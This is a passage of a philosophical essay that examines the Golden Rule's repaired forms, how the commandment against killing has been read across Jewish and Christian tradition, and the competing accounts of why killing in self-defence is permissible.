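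This is a good answer to the criminal, but imagining every position doesn't by itself tell the judge or the doctor how to combine the preferences they imagine. Hare gave equal weight to equally strong preferences and looked for the principle that would satisfy them best overall, which is a form of utilitarianism. Another doctor could imagine being Anna and being Ben just as vividly but toss a coin, because she cares more about giving each an equal chance. It is hard to see what logical mistake she would be making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly questions whether Hare could derive equal weighting from the logic of "ought" and "I".

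Pogge draws a weaker conclusion from human equality. He thinks people need a single standard for how much priority anyone may give to their own interests, and this standard can allow some priority. A man who spends his savings on a holiday instead of giving them to strangers may be willing for strangers to do the same. He can pass Gensler's test, and perhaps Pogge's, although Hare's equal weighting would seem to count against the holiday if we applied it directly to his choice.

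The method also requires a list of the people affected, which can be controversial. *Abortion and the Golden Rule* (Hare, 1975) extends the rule to say that we should do to others what we are glad others did to us. Most of us are glad that nobody ended the pregnancy that led to our birth, so Hare concludes that, other things being equal, we should not end a pregnancy that would lead to a life like ours. "Other things being equal" leaves room for the woman's interests. But someone who denies that a merely possible person is one of the "others" will reject the argument before weighing any interests, and taking each affected person's position in turn can't settle who counts as affected.

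### The fanatic

Some people would accept the instruction that B rejected. B might have believed so firmly in imprisoning debtors that he was willing to go to prison himself. Hare called such a person a fanatic. The most troubling case is a Nazi who wants to exterminate the Jews and sincerely says that he should die too if he turned out to be Jewish.

*Ideas Endangering Peace*, on Papers Past, reports a 1966 lecture in New Zealand in which Hare contrasted fanatics with nationalists. A nationalist pursues his own country's interests and disregards everybody else's. He is open to Hare's argument because he is unlikely to accept other countries treating his that way. But a fanatic pursues an ideal at the expense of all other interests, including his own, so an appeal to what he would suffer in his victim's place doesn't move him.

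It is much easier to say "then I should die too" than to mean it. Hare thought that people who properly imagined the victim's position might find they could not sincerely accept that conclusion. In *Freedom and Reason*, however, he admitted that a real fanatic could escape the argument.

Hare later tried to close this gap by treating ideals as preferences, which count according to how strong and how common they are. If the Nazi imagines being one of his victims, he has to give the victim's desire to live the same weight as if it were his own. Once he does this for every victim, their desire to live is bound to outweigh his desire to see them dead. Putting his ideal first because it is his own would be a kind of egoism.

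This gives the right verdict on the Nazi, but apparently for the wrong reason. Suppose one man's desire to live has a strength of 1,000, and each of 20,000 persecutors wants him dead with a strength of 0.1. The persecutors' preferences add up to 2,000, so the calculation favours killing him. Hare could reply that such cases are very unlikely, and he may be right. But most people think the killing would be wrong however many persecutors there were.

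Gensler's rule deals with the fanatic differently, by excluding a Nazi who has not imagined his victims' situation or who would not really consent to die in it. The proviso about flawed desires may also exclude one whose hatred depends on false beliefs about Jews. If a Nazi meets all these conditions, he is consistent, and Gensler's rule provides no further objection to him. That doesn't mean he may kill anyone, any more than it means Tapper's carefree debtor may keep the $100.

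### Deriving Gensler's rule

Gensler gets his rule from two requirements of consistency. People should keep their actions and attitudes in line with their moral beliefs, which includes acting only as they believe permissible. And they should judge like cases alike. Suppose that Carol reads her flatmate Dan's diary. If she is consistent, then:

1. She believes that it is permissible for her to read Dan's diary, because she acts only as she believes permissible.
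2. She believes that it would be permissible for Dan to read her diary if their situations were exactly reversed, because she judges like cases alike.
3. She is willing for Dan to read her diary in the reversed situation, because her attitudes fit her beliefs.

So if Carol reads the diary but is unwilling for Dan to read hers in the same situation, she is inconsistent. The same steps work for any act A and person X, so nobody can consistently do A to X while being unwilling to have A done to themselves in the same situation.

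This derivation starts from "permissible", whereas Hare's debtor argument starts from "ought". B therefore can't escape it by saying that imprisoning A is morally indifferent, because anything morally indifferent is permissible.

The second step depends on universalizability, which some philosophers reject. LeMasters reports an objection from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre imagines a man who says he ought not to fight in a war but can't condemn responsible people who do. MacIntyre thinks this is a genuine moral judgement, though the man won't apply it to everyone. MacIntyre also mentions Captain Oates, the polar explorer who walked out into the snow to give his companions a better chance of surviving. Oates need not have thought that everyone in his position ought to do the same.

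These examples may be a problem for Hare, but they don't damage the derivation, because the pacifist and Oates both demand more of themselves than of others. The second step only rules out demanding less of oneself, as Carol does if she thinks she may read Dan's diary but he may not read hers. A counterexample would need someone who rightly allowed himself something he denied to others in exactly the same situation, and it is hard to think of one.

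Another critic, Don Locke, objected that universalizability is trivial because it amounts to the claim that cases are alike unless they are different. This is partly true when two real cases differ in many ways and people disagree about which differences matter. Gensler's rule mostly avoids this problem because the imagined case is exactly like the real one except for who is in which position.

The third step seems more open to doubt. A chess player thinks it permissible for her opponent to take her queen, but she doesn't want him to. So by "willing" Gensler has to mean something weaker than wanting, like consenting or not objecting. The chess player consents to the capture in that sense, as the judge consents to prison for murderers. But the weaker the sense of "willing", the less the rule adds to the requirement to judge like cases alike. If it means only "not thinking it wrong", the rule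 just forbids Carol to do to Dan what she would think wrong if he did it to her. This is sound advice, but it is close to the principle Sidgwick put in the Golden Rule's place, and it won't help Carol if her views about diaries are wrong.

### Which half to give up

The derived rule forbids a combination, like "don't drink and drive", which a person can obey either by staying sober or by not driving. Carol can become consistent either by leaving Dan's diary alone or by becoming willing for him to read hers.

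Gensler's version of the rule differs from the mistaken version, "if you are unwilling that anyone do A to you, don't do A to others". Suppose a judge realizes that she is unwilling for a court to imprison her even if she commits a murder. The mistaken version implies that she must let murderers go, which is what Kant's criminal wanted. Gensler's version implies only that she must change something. She could stop sentencing murderers, or she could accept that a court should treat her as it treats them, and the second seems much better.

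The white hotel owner in Parfit's example turns black guests away but is unwilling for anyone to exclude him in their situation. Like the judge, he could change either his act or his attitude. He could open his hotel to everybody, or he could become a fanatic by hardening himself until he was willing to suffer the same exclusion. He ought to change his act, whereas the judge ought to change their attitude. The Golden Rule can't explain this difference, because both begin with the same kind of inconsistency and either change would remove it.

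Hare saw this limit in his own argument. LeMasters quotes him as saying that ethics "makes logically impossible certain combinations of moral and other prescriptions". The limit matters less in practice than it might seem, because few people can make themselves willing to suffer torture or starvation. A torturer who takes the rule seriously will therefore usually find it easier to stop torturing. But this depends on human psychology, and it doesn't hold for the people who worried Hare, who are willing to suffer what they inflict on others.

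### A rule for small groups

Judges and Nazis may be poor test cases for the Golden Rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the rule probably began as advice for dealing with clan members, neighbours, friends and co-workers, and that traditional societies took "others" to mean a person's peers. Peers share many assumptions, such as how a parent should treat a child, and these settle questions that the rule's wording leaves open. They also deal with one another face to face, so a man who takes favours and never returns them can't hide it for long, and his generous neighbours run less risk of exploitation. On this account, the rule's main use is to remind people that they are not the only ones who matter.

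This plausibly explains why the rule has been so useful despite its counterexamples. It is less successful as a defence of the literal rule, because many of the counterexamples arise within families. A brother can give his sister a puppy that she has no room for, and a mother with two sons and one ticket to a match faces a mild form of the doctor's problem. Shared assumptions may prevent these mistakes, but if so, they do it by correcting the rule.

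Restricting the rule to peers is also morally troubling. The hotel owner may treat every white neighbour impeccably, and such a rule would give him no reason to think about the guests he turns away. The encyclopedia itself says that the message became more radical when Jesus and his circle applied it to lepers, Samaritans and the poor. Anyone who thinks this was an improvement has a reason not to confine the rule to the group in which it started.

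Pogge accepts that the Golden Rule doesn't work as a strict criterion of right and wrong, but he thinks it contains the insights that we should take other people's interests into account and recognise them as our equals. In his view, both insights hold for strangers as much as for neighbours.

### The status of the repaired rule

Gensler's rule is more precise than either of these insights, and it may well have no exceptions, but only if we read it as a requirement of consistency. Suppose the judge who is unwilling to go to prison herself sentences a murderer after a fair trial. She acts rightly, so the claim that "it is wrong to do to others what you are unwilling to undergo in the same situation" is false. Her fault is that her attitude to her own case is inconsistent with what she does to other people.

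People therefore can't work out their duties from the repaired rule alone. It can show someone that his actions and attitudes are inconsistent, which is often enough to make him notice that he is treating another person badly. But to know whether to change the action or the attitude, he needs other moral beliefs, including beliefs about what people deserve and what nobody may do to them.

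## What does the commandment against killing forbid?

People who accept the commandment "thou shalt not kill" have disagreed for many centuries about which killings it forbids, even though it seems to supply a belief that the Golden Rule lacks, namely that nobody may kill anyone else. Some of the disagreement is about what a Hebrew verb means, but a perfect translation would not resolve all of it.

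### *Ratzach* and *harag*

In Hebrew the commandment is *lo tirtzach*, "not" followed by a form of the verb *ratzach*. Hebrew also has a more general verb, *harag*, which covers both justified and unjustified killing. Translators who write "You shall not murder" rely on the contrast between the two verbs.

The classic argument for translating the commandment's verb, *ratzach*, as "murder" comes from Rashbam, a twelfth-century rabbi whose commentary Lockshin (2016) translates in *Does the Torah Differentiate Between Murder and Killing?* Rashbam claims that *ratzach* means unjustified killing wherever it appears, as in the rebuke to King Ahab, who killed the innocent Naboth and took his property. The verb *harag* is used both for Cain's killing of Abel and for a lawful execution in Leviticus. Rashbam adds that he made this argument to some Christians, whose Latin Bible blurred the distinction,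 and that they admitted he was right. His younger contemporary Joseph Bekhor Shor compared *ratzach* to the French word *meurtre* and defined it as unlawful killing.

Rashbam's claim about the word is itself a universal generalisation, and a few verses refute it. Deuteronomy 4:42 uses *ratzach* for someone who kills a neighbour unwittingly. Numbers 35 sets up cities of refuge, where an accidental killer is safe from the "blood avenger", the person entitled to avenge the death. If the killer leaves the city, the avenger incurs no bloodguilt for killing him, but verse 27 still uses *ratzach* for that killing. Verse 30 uses the same verb for putting a murderer to death on the evidence of witnesses, where "murder" would not make sense as a translation.

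Rashbam knew about the verse in Deuteronomy and replied that the passage is mainly about premeditated murder, and that the word carries over to the accidental case. This might explain why the word is used for accidental killing, but it can't explain verse 30, which he doesn't discuss. The nineteenth-century scholar Samuel David Luzzatto thought it inconceivable that the Torah would use *ratzach* for the act of a court, so he took verse 30 to be about the avenger. Even if he was right, the verb still applies to a killing that the law permits. Isaac Abarbanel had already concluded in the fifteenth century that *ratzach* simply means "kill".

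In *Do Not Kill or Do Not Murder*, Fields sorts the uses of the commandment's verb by meaning. Lockshin thinks it almost always means murder, but Fields's list has slightly more accidental killings than deliberate ones, largely because the passages on cities of refuge repeat the word. In one use, the killer is a lion. Fields concludes that "murder" is too narrow and "kill" too broad, and that the commandment probably forbids murder and manslaughter but not authorised executions. This seems the best reading of the evidence, although a command can't stop people from having accidents and can at most require them to be careful.

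### Bailey's wider reading

In *"You Shall Not Kill" or "You Shall Not Murder"?*, Bailey (2005), a professor of Hebrew scripture, defends the translation "kill". She writes that English Bibles changed to "murder" in the last third of the twentieth century, while Roman Catholic translations kept "kill". According to a review by O'Connor (2006), *Killing words*, Bailey thinks the commandment forbids taking human life for any reason, which would include war, capital punishment, shooting in self-defence, and even going along with killing by one's government.

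Bailey argues that the change of wording was political, and that evangelical Protestants, who were becoming more sympathetic to the military, began it and other groups followed. Perhaps they did, but a political motive doesn't make the translation wrong, and Rashbam argued for "murder" some eight hundred years earlier. Her evidence about the verb is stronger. It shows that *ratzach* covers more than "murder" does, but not that it covers everything "kill" does, since none of the uses Fields lists describes a soldier killing an enemy in battle.

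The usual objection to Bailey's reading is that it contradicts the rest of the Bible. In a letter that Philologos (2004) printed in *You shall not murder*, the philosopher Berel Lang says that a ban on all killing would rule out capital punishment and make Judaism pacifist even in wartime. He thinks these views may be admirable but are "certainly not biblical". Bailey replies that many people wrote the Bible over a long period, so it is bound to be inconsistent, and that the Ten Commandments carry more weight than the laws around them. O'Connor finds her case about the verb persuasive but notes that she is now choosing one verse over others. A further difficulty is that whoever placed the commandment one chapter before a list of capital crimes presumably thought the two were compatible.

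Gerald Blidstein, whose work Lockshin discusses, takes a more moderate view. He accepts that biblical law authorises killing in war, self-defence and execution, but he thinks the Torah teaches people to abhor all killing, even the killing it permits, by using one word for the murderer, the accidental killer and the avenger. This is close to saying that there is always a pro tanto reason against killing. But Blidstein may read too much into a few verses. Lockshin allows that the usage may just be inconsistent, and *harag* could be used for killings that nobody condemned.

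### Killing that biblical law authorises

Exodus 21 prescribes death for deliberate killing, kidnapping, and striking or cursing a parent. Deuteronomy 20 requires the Israelites to offer peace to a distant city before besieging it. If the city resists, they are to kill the men but spare the women and children. In the cities of the promised land, they are to kill everyone. Few people today would defend all of these laws, but they make it very hard to believe that their compilers understood the commandment as a ban on all killing.

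Exodus 22 makes a more familiar exception for killing a thief who is breaking in. The translation on Biblia says there is "no bloodguilt" for this unless "the sun has risen on him". The *ESV Reformation Study Bible* on Bible Gateway explains that confronting an unknown burglar at night could endanger the householder's life, whereas people could easily identify a daytime thief.

In the Talmud (Sefaria translation), the sage Rava explains this law by reasoning that people don't stand by while someone takes their property. A burglar knows this, so he must have decided to kill the owner if the owner resists. The owner may therefore kill him first. The permission is based on the threat to life, not the theft, so it doesn't apply when there is no such threat. A son may not kill his father for breaking into the son's house, because the rabbis presume that a father would never kill his son.

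The rabbis also took the sunrise as a metaphor for certainty, but two early teachings draw opposite conclusions from it. Under one, the owner may kill the burglar only if it is as clear as the sun that the burglar means to kill. Under the other, the owner may kill him unless it is as clear as the sun that he comes in peace. The Talmud reconciles the two, but their conflict shows that an exception for self-defence can leave open how sure a person must be that he is in danger. Someone who hears a stranger downstairs usually can't be certain either way.

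### The law of the pursuer

Rabbinic law extends the permission to third parties. Under the law of the pursuer, or *rodef*, a bystander may kill someone who is chasing another person to murder them. In the Talmud passage on Sefaria, the rabbis first suggest deriving this from Leviticus 19:16, "You shall not stand idly by the blood of another." They then object that the verse proves only a duty to rescue people, for example from drowning, not a permission to kill for their sake. So they turn to Deuteronomy 22, which concerns the rape of a betrothed woman in a field where there was "none to save her". They infer that if someone had been there, he should have saved her by any means. Since the passage compares the rape to murder, they apply the same rule to a would-be murderer.

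This does not permit executing criminals in advance. Idolatry and breaking the Sabbath were also capital crimes, but nobody may kill a person to prevent them. The offender must receive a warning and then a trial.

The law still protects the attacker's life, since the rescuer may kill him only if there is no other way to save the woman. Maimonides, the medieval codifier of Jewish law, held that someone who kills a pursuer when a lesser injury would have stopped him is guilty of murder, although no court may execute the killer for it.

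People can abuse even an exception as careful as this one. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, appealed to the law of the pursuer, arguing that Rabin's peace agreement endangered Jewish lives. His critics answered that the law covers only an imminent attack on a particular victim. They were surely right, but they had to interpret the exception, just as others have had to interpret the commandment.

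### Augustine's exceptions

Augustine gives a very different list in *City of God*, written in the early fifth century. He says God has made two kinds of exception to the law against killing. One is killing under a just law that applies generally, which covers executions and lawful wars. The other is killing on a special command from God to a particular person, such as Abraham, who was ready to sacrifice his son. Augustine compares someone who kills with this authority to a sword in another's hand, and says the killer is not responsible for the death. He considers anyone else who kills a human being, whether himself or another, guilty of murder.

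Augustine makes no separate exception for private self-defence. By his account, the woman whose attacker has broken into her house would be a murderer if she killed him, unless a just general law covered her. For the rabbis, the threat to the victim is enough to justify killing the attacker, and any bystander may do it, whereas for Augustine the justification depends almost entirely on who authorised the killing.

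Augustine calls these cases exceptions but also says that people who kill in them "have by no means violated the commandment". Both can be true if the commandment included the exceptions from the start. But then the words "thou shalt not kill" leave out much of the commandment, and a reader can't infer the rest from them.

### The Catechism and the death penalty

The Vatican's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic teaching, interprets the commandment through another verse from Exodus, "Do not slay the innocent and the righteous." It describes the law against deliberately murdering an innocent person as "universally valid" and says self-defence is "not an exception" to it. Quoting Thomas Aquinas, the Catechism explains that the defender intends to save her own life, not to kill her attacker. This applies the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm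 one may not intend is sometimes permissible as a side effect.

An execution can't be permissible for that reason, because an executioner has failed if the prisoner survives, whereas a woman who drives her attacker away without killing him has achieved what she wanted. Even so, the Catechism used to allow the death penalty when it was the only practicable way to protect human lives from an aggressor. It added that such cases were very rare, "if not practically non-existent".

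In 2018 Pope Francis removed this exception. The revised paragraph, in the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *New revision of number 2267 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church* (2018), calls the death penalty "inadmissible" because it is an attack on human dignity. It mentions a growing awareness that criminals keep their dignity, a new understanding of punishment by the state, and better systems of detention. Pope Leo XIV repeated the teaching in October 2026, as Fortune's *Pope says death penalty is 'inadmissible'* (2026) reports.

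The Congregation, the Vatican's office for doctrine, says in its *Letter to the Bishops regarding the new revision of number 2267* (2018) that the change develops earlier teaching without contradicting it. It argues that execution was once an acceptable way to protect the public because prisons were less secure. This would explain why executions became unnecessary, but the old wording already allowed for that. The appeal to dignity goes further, because if murderers never lose their dignity, then executing them was an attack on it in the Middle Ages too.

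The two reasons can give different answers. Suppose people stranded on an island have no way to confine a man who has killed twice and plans to kill again. They may be allowed to execute him if executions are wrong because prisons make them unnecessary, but not if executions are wrong because they attack a dignity that nobody can lose. The revised text seems to support the second answer, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that nothing in the earlier teaching was mistaken.

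Whichever explanation is right, the commandment's wording stayed the same while the list of exceptions changed. The Catholic Church accepted an exception for execution in 2017 but no longer did by 2019. The contrast with Augustine is even greater. He excuses the executioner but makes no clear exception for the woman defending herself, while the Catechism now excuses her and condemns the execution.

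### Three readings

These disputes leave three main ways to understand the commandment. The plainest is "never kill", which is informative but has many apparent counterexamples. These include killing in self-defence, a bystander killing a murderous pursuer to stop him, and the accident in Deuteronomy 19, where a man's axe head flies off its handle and kills his neighbour. Only a very strict pacifist would condemn the first two, and hardly anybody would condemn the man with the axe.

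"Never murder" avoids all of these counterexamples if "murder" means wrongful killing, but then the rule is empty, as Anscombe noticed. In October 2026 the US Defense Department announced plans to livestream the execution of Nidal Hasan, who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Cardinal Parolin, the pope's deputy, condemned the plan and restated the church's total opposition to the death penalty. A supporter of the execution could agree with Parolin that murder is always wrong but deny that this execution would be murder, so the rule doesn't settle their dispute.

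The commandment still has some use. Ahab presumably already knew that killing Naboth for his property was wrong. He lacked the will to refrain, and a solemn command might have helped with that. But a rule like this can only strengthen a judgement that somebody has already made.

"Never intentionally kill an innocent person" is an informative rule. It forbids bombing a city in order to kill its civilians, whatever the bombing would achieve. It doesn't forbid killing the knifeman, who is not innocent, or killing someone accidentally with an axe. Nor does it forbid executing the guilty, so anyone who shares the Catechism's present view needs another rule to forbid that. The rule is informative only if "innocent" means something like "not attacking anyone and not guilty of a serious crime". If it meant "someone whom it would be wrong to kill", the rule would be circular again. Because the rule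 has definite content, it could be false, and philosophers have invented many cases to show that it is.

### Can "murder" be defined without "wrong"?

Defenders of "never murder" can reply that the charge of emptiness depends on a bad definition of murder. Bekhor Shor defines murder as killing that is against the law, without mentioning moral wrongness. A person can look up the law, so "never kill unlawfully" gives guidance.

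But this makes the moral rule depend on whatever the law happens to be. If a government legalised the killing of an unpopular minority, those killings would not be murder by this definition, and the rule would not forbid them. The Catechism rejects this, saying that public authority can't justify a murder by commanding it. A bad law can also forbid too much. If a state made no allowance for self-defence, the woman would be a murderer under the definition, and the rule would wrongly forbid what she did. One could require the law to be just, but then people would need to know which killings a just law forbids.

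The other option is to define murder by describing the act, as Numbers 35 does. In the translation in Williams Bible's *Numbers 35*, anyone who strikes a person dead with an iron instrument, or with a stone or wooden weapon that could kill, is a murderer. The next verses, in Posen Library's *Asylum Cities*, add anyone who kills another by pushing or striking him in hatred. They exclude a man who drops a stone on somebody by accident, "though he was not an enemy of his and did not seek his harm". A court could apply these tests without first deciding whether the killing was wrong.

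So the reply answers the charge of circularity, but a definition of this kind exposes the rule to counterexamples again. The blood avenger may well strike with iron and in hatred, yet Numbers 35 authorises him to kill. If murder requires hatred, a nephew who poisons his rich uncle without hating him is not a murderer. But a soldier who shoots an enemy is a murderer if intending someone's death is enough. These results are reasons to improve the definition, and the best-known attempt is "intentionally killing an innocent person".

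## Why may a person kill in self-defence?

If murder means "intentionally killing an innocent person", the woman who kills the man with the knife is not a murderer. But this definition doesn't explain why his guilt matters, since she may not kill someone who is guilty of a serious crime but isn't attacking her.

McMahan lists the features of the case in which killing in self-defence is easiest to justify. The attacker's present actions threaten someone's life. He means to do it and has no justification or excuse, so he is to blame. His victim didn't provoke him, and nothing short of killing him would protect her as well. She does him no significantly greater harm than he would do her, and she hurts no bystanders. The woman's case has all of these features, and any of them might make the killing permissible. To find out which do, philosophers invent cases that lack one or two. McMahan suspects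 that self-defence has several independent justifications, which are hard to tell apart in the plain case because they all apply.

### Aquinas and double effect

Thomas Aquinas begins *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, with the arguments against killing in self-defence. One is Augustine's insistence, also found in one of his letters, that killing requires public authority. Another is that nobody may commit adultery to save his own life, and murder is a worse sin.

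Aquinas answers, in a passage the Catechism quotes, that a single act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. The woman's blow saves her life and kills her attacker, but the death is "beside the intention", so the blow is lawful as long as she uses no more force than she needs. A private person may not intend to kill, though a soldier or an officer of the law may do so for the public good. This lets Aquinas agree with Augustine, whom he takes to be condemning only people who intend the death. He replies to the argument about adultery that adultery, unlike a defensive blow, is not by its nature directed at saving a life.

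Later theologians developed this answer into the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces four conditions from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, under which a person may cause a serious harm:

1. The act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent does not will the bad effect, and would avoid it if she could get the good effect without it.
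3. The good effect comes from the act and not from the bad effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

The usual example is two bomber pilots. One bombs a military target, knowing the blast will also kill nearby civilians. The other bombs civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. Both raids may kill the same number of people, but the second pilot uses the deaths as his means, so his raid fails the second and third conditions.

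Many defenders look more like the second pilot. If only a shot to the head will stop the man with the knife, the shot saves the woman by killing him, so his death seems to be the means of saving her. McMahan holds that people who kill in self-defence typically do so intentionally, because they deliberately do something to the attacker that they believe will kill him.

Someone defending Aquinas could reply that the woman needs the man only to stop, and would be glad if he survived. But the same reasoning would excuse a person under gunfire who grabs a bystander and uses him as a shield, a case Thomson (1991) mentions in *Self-Defense*. That person needs only the bystander's body in front of him, and he too would be glad if the bystander survived. If the woman doesn't intend a death, neither does he, and the doctrine no longer explains why he may not do it. Philosophers call this the problem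 of closeness, and according to the encyclopedia no clear solution has emerged.

The encyclopedia also suggests a looser reading, in which Aquinas only warns defenders not to make killing their goal, since someone who aims to kill will be more vicious than defence requires. This is sensible advice about how to fight, but it doesn't explain why the woman may strike a fatal blow when nothing less will save her.

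Thomson doubts that intentions affect what people may do at all. She imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. It would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on which one he aims to destroy. She also describes Alfred, who gives his dying wife what he thinks is poison. It happens to be the only cure for her illness, so he may give it to her, although he means to kill her. The example shows that a bad intention doesn't always make an act wrong, but it is weaker evidence that intentions never matter, because Alfred's wife needs the cure and nobody is harmed.

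Double effect has another problem, which doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Its four conditions leave out the difference between a man who is attacking someone and a man who is merely in the way. In another of Thomson's cases, a villain is shooting at someone whose only escape is across a bridge that will hold one person. A man is already on it, and he will fall to his death if she runs onto it. She doesn't need him to be there, so his death would be a side effect. One person would die and one would live, just as when the woman kills the intruder. Aquinas says people are bound to take more care of their own lives than of other people's, which seems to count in favour of running. Yet Thomson thinks it plain that she may not run onto the bridge.

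### Liability and numbers

Most philosophers now explain this difference by appealing to rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021, revised September 2026) distinguishes two ways of justifying harm to someone who hasn't agreed to it. A lesser-evil justification applies when the victim has a right against the harm, but infringing that right prevents something much worse, as when somebody diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. A liability justification applies when the person has no right against the harm in the circumstances, so the harm doesn't wrong him.

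The difference affects whether the person harmed may complain or resist. The one person in the trolley's path has grounds for complaint and a claim to compensation, and perhaps he may even resist. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) describes a pilot in a just war who is about to bomb a military site. The blast will kill innocent civilians across the border in a neutral country. McMahan thinks that even if the raid is justified, the civilians may shoot the pilot down to save themselves, and he may fire first to stop them. The British philosopher Helen Frowe disagrees about similar cases, because she thinks morality can't require an act and also permit someone to prevent it. The man with the knife, by contrast, can't complain if the woman shoots him, and he can't justify shooting her first as self-defence.

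The number of lives saved can't explain why a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. Killing him saves one life and ends one, so his death is not the lesser evil by any ordinary count. If the count decided the matter, the victim would have to give in to two attackers. *Self-Defense and Culpability* (Arneson 2018) argues that she may kill a whole army of villainous attackers if she has to, though surely not a billion of them. People's judgements change quickly when the attackers are not to blame. Arneson suggests that she might be allowed to kill a few blameless attackers, and perhaps only one person who was falling on her. He takes this as evidence that fault matters a great deal.

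Being liable to be killed is different from deserving to die. McMahan points out that if someone deserves death, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody is in danger, whereas liability gives no such reason. Thomson argues similarly that the defender is not punishing her attacker, because if she were, she could kill him even when she didn't need to.

### Four accounts of liability

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable, and they test their accounts on cases where the person who poses the threat is blameless. McMahan's careful driver maintains his car well and always drives attentively, but a freak accident sends it towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up. In Robert Nozick's case, the wind blows a woman down a well. She will land on a man trapped at the bottom, killing him but surviving herself, unless he vaporises her with a ray gun. In another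 of McMahan's cases, a man's car breaks down and he knocks at the nearest house to ask for a telephone. He doesn't know that his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped from prison nearby. The homeowner reasonably takes him for the murderer and is about to kill him.

The table gives the verdicts of the four main accounts on these people and on an ordinary murderous attacker. An "unjust threat" is a threat of harm to which the victim is not liable.

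| Account | What makes a person liable | Attacker | Careful driver | Falling woman | Mistaken homeowner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Being to blame for an unjust threat | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Rights-based (or causal) | Being about to violate the victim's right not to be killed | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Responsibility | Being morally responsible for an unjust threat | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Liable |
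| Moral status | Being responsible for an unjust threat, and treating the victim as if he lacked a right that he has | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

**Culpability.** *Culpable Aggression* (Ferzan 2012) holds that defensive force doesn't wrong an aggressor who, without justification or excuse, intends to kill the defender or is reckless about killing him. The same applies to someone who knowingly behaves in a way that may make the defender believe they are such an aggressor, which would cover a prankster who points a realistic toy gun at a stranger.

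Most people find the account too strict. It implies that the pedestrian and the innocent twin would wrong the driver and the homeowner by fighting back, because the driver and the homeowner are not to blame. As McMahan describes Ferzan's view, force against people who are not culpable may be excusable but is never justified. It is hard to believe that the twin, who only wanted to use the telephone, acts wrongly if he stops the homeowner from killing him.

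McMahan also doubts that culpability alone can explain why a culpable person may be killed. Suppose a villain is pulling the trigger of a gun that his intended victim has secretly emptied, while a second villain is about to shoot the victim through a basement window. The victim can survive only by shooting the first villain, so that his body blocks the window. McMahan thinks this is permissible, although the first villain threatens nobody. But the first villain might instead have noticed that his gun was empty and not tried to fire, or made his attempt a year ago, or just been a thoroughly nasty man. If blame is enough without a threat, McMahan can't find a principled place to draw the line among these cases.

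**The rights-based account.** Thomson reaches her account by taking features away from the plain case. In her version of it, a man who hates you is chasing you across a meadow in a truck, and you have an anti-tank gun. She thinks you may still fire if the driver is blameless because someone has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. And you may deflect a fat man whom a villain has pushed off a cliff towards you, even though he is not doing anything but fall and will die if you deflect him. Her explanation of all three cases runs as follows:

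1. You have a right that he not kill you.
2. So if he kills you, he will violate that right.
3. He will kill you unless you kill him.
4. So he has no right that you not kill him, and you may do it.

The same reasoning explains why the first driver may not shoot back. He lost his right by driving at you, so you are not about to violate it. It also explains why a person may not kill a bystander to save one other person, since the bystander is not about to violate anybody's right.

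The second step is the doubtful one. McMahan objects that a falling boulder or a charging tiger can kill people but can't violate their rights, and that the fat man has no more control over his fall than a boulder has. Thomson can reply that the fat man, unlike a boulder, is a moral agent and can therefore have duties. The encyclopedia supports this reply with the example of someone who forgets a lunch appointment and so fails in a duty without choosing to. But that person could have written the appointment down, and the fat man had no way to prevent his fall.

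Frowe has a different objection. Suppose someone maliciously blocks the only way out of a burning building. He is presumably liable to whatever force is needed to move him. But if a person can violate rights without acting or being at fault, then someone who has fainted in the doorway must be liable too. Thomson thinks that people may not kill innocent obstructors, but her account gives her no obvious way to distinguish the person who fainted from the malicious one.

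**Responsibility.** McMahan and Michael Otsuka take a middle position. Otsuka counts a person as responsible for a threat if she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that what she is doing is dangerous. The falling woman is not acting, so she does not meet the last two conditions. Otsuka argues that she is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander, so if the man in the well may not kill a bystander to save himself, he may not kill her either.

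The driver is liable on this account, though he is blameless. He chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to other people. Either he or the pedestrian now has to die, and McMahan thinks it fairer that the driver should, because he took the risk. McMahan admits that the difference between them is slight. If they could share the harm, the pedestrian might have to accept an injury instead of killing the driver. The homeowner is liable because she knows that she is threatening a man's life, and so she must make sure that he isn't innocent.

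Critics think this is too weak a reason to kill someone. The pedestrian also chose to go out, knowing that cars sometimes leave the road, so critics ask why the two shouldn't toss a coin to decide who lives. McMahan's own telephone example makes the difficulty worse. A villain has rigged a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb. McMahan says the caller is not liable, because phoning people is not a risky activity. But there is always an extremely small chance that one's phone has been rigged, and the chance of a fatal accident is also very small each time a careful driver sets out. It seems odd that a small difference in probability should make the driver, but not the caller, lose his right to life.

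The homeowner's case also raises a problem. Suppose the escaped prisoner is a child-killer and the homeowner has a child asleep upstairs. On her evidence, she is morally required to shoot. It may be fair to make people bear the consequences of gambles they chose to take, but as far as she could tell, it would have been wrong to refuse this one.

**Moral status.** Jonathan Quong agrees that liability requires responsibility, but he distinguishes the driver from the homeowner. According to the encyclopedia, he argues that careful driving is a justified practice because of its benefits, so nobody has a right against other people driving carefully. The driver can therefore set out without assuming anything false about the pedestrian's rights. The homeowner's shot makes sense only if the man at her door has lost his right to life. She is liable because he hasn't lost it and she treats him as if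 he had.

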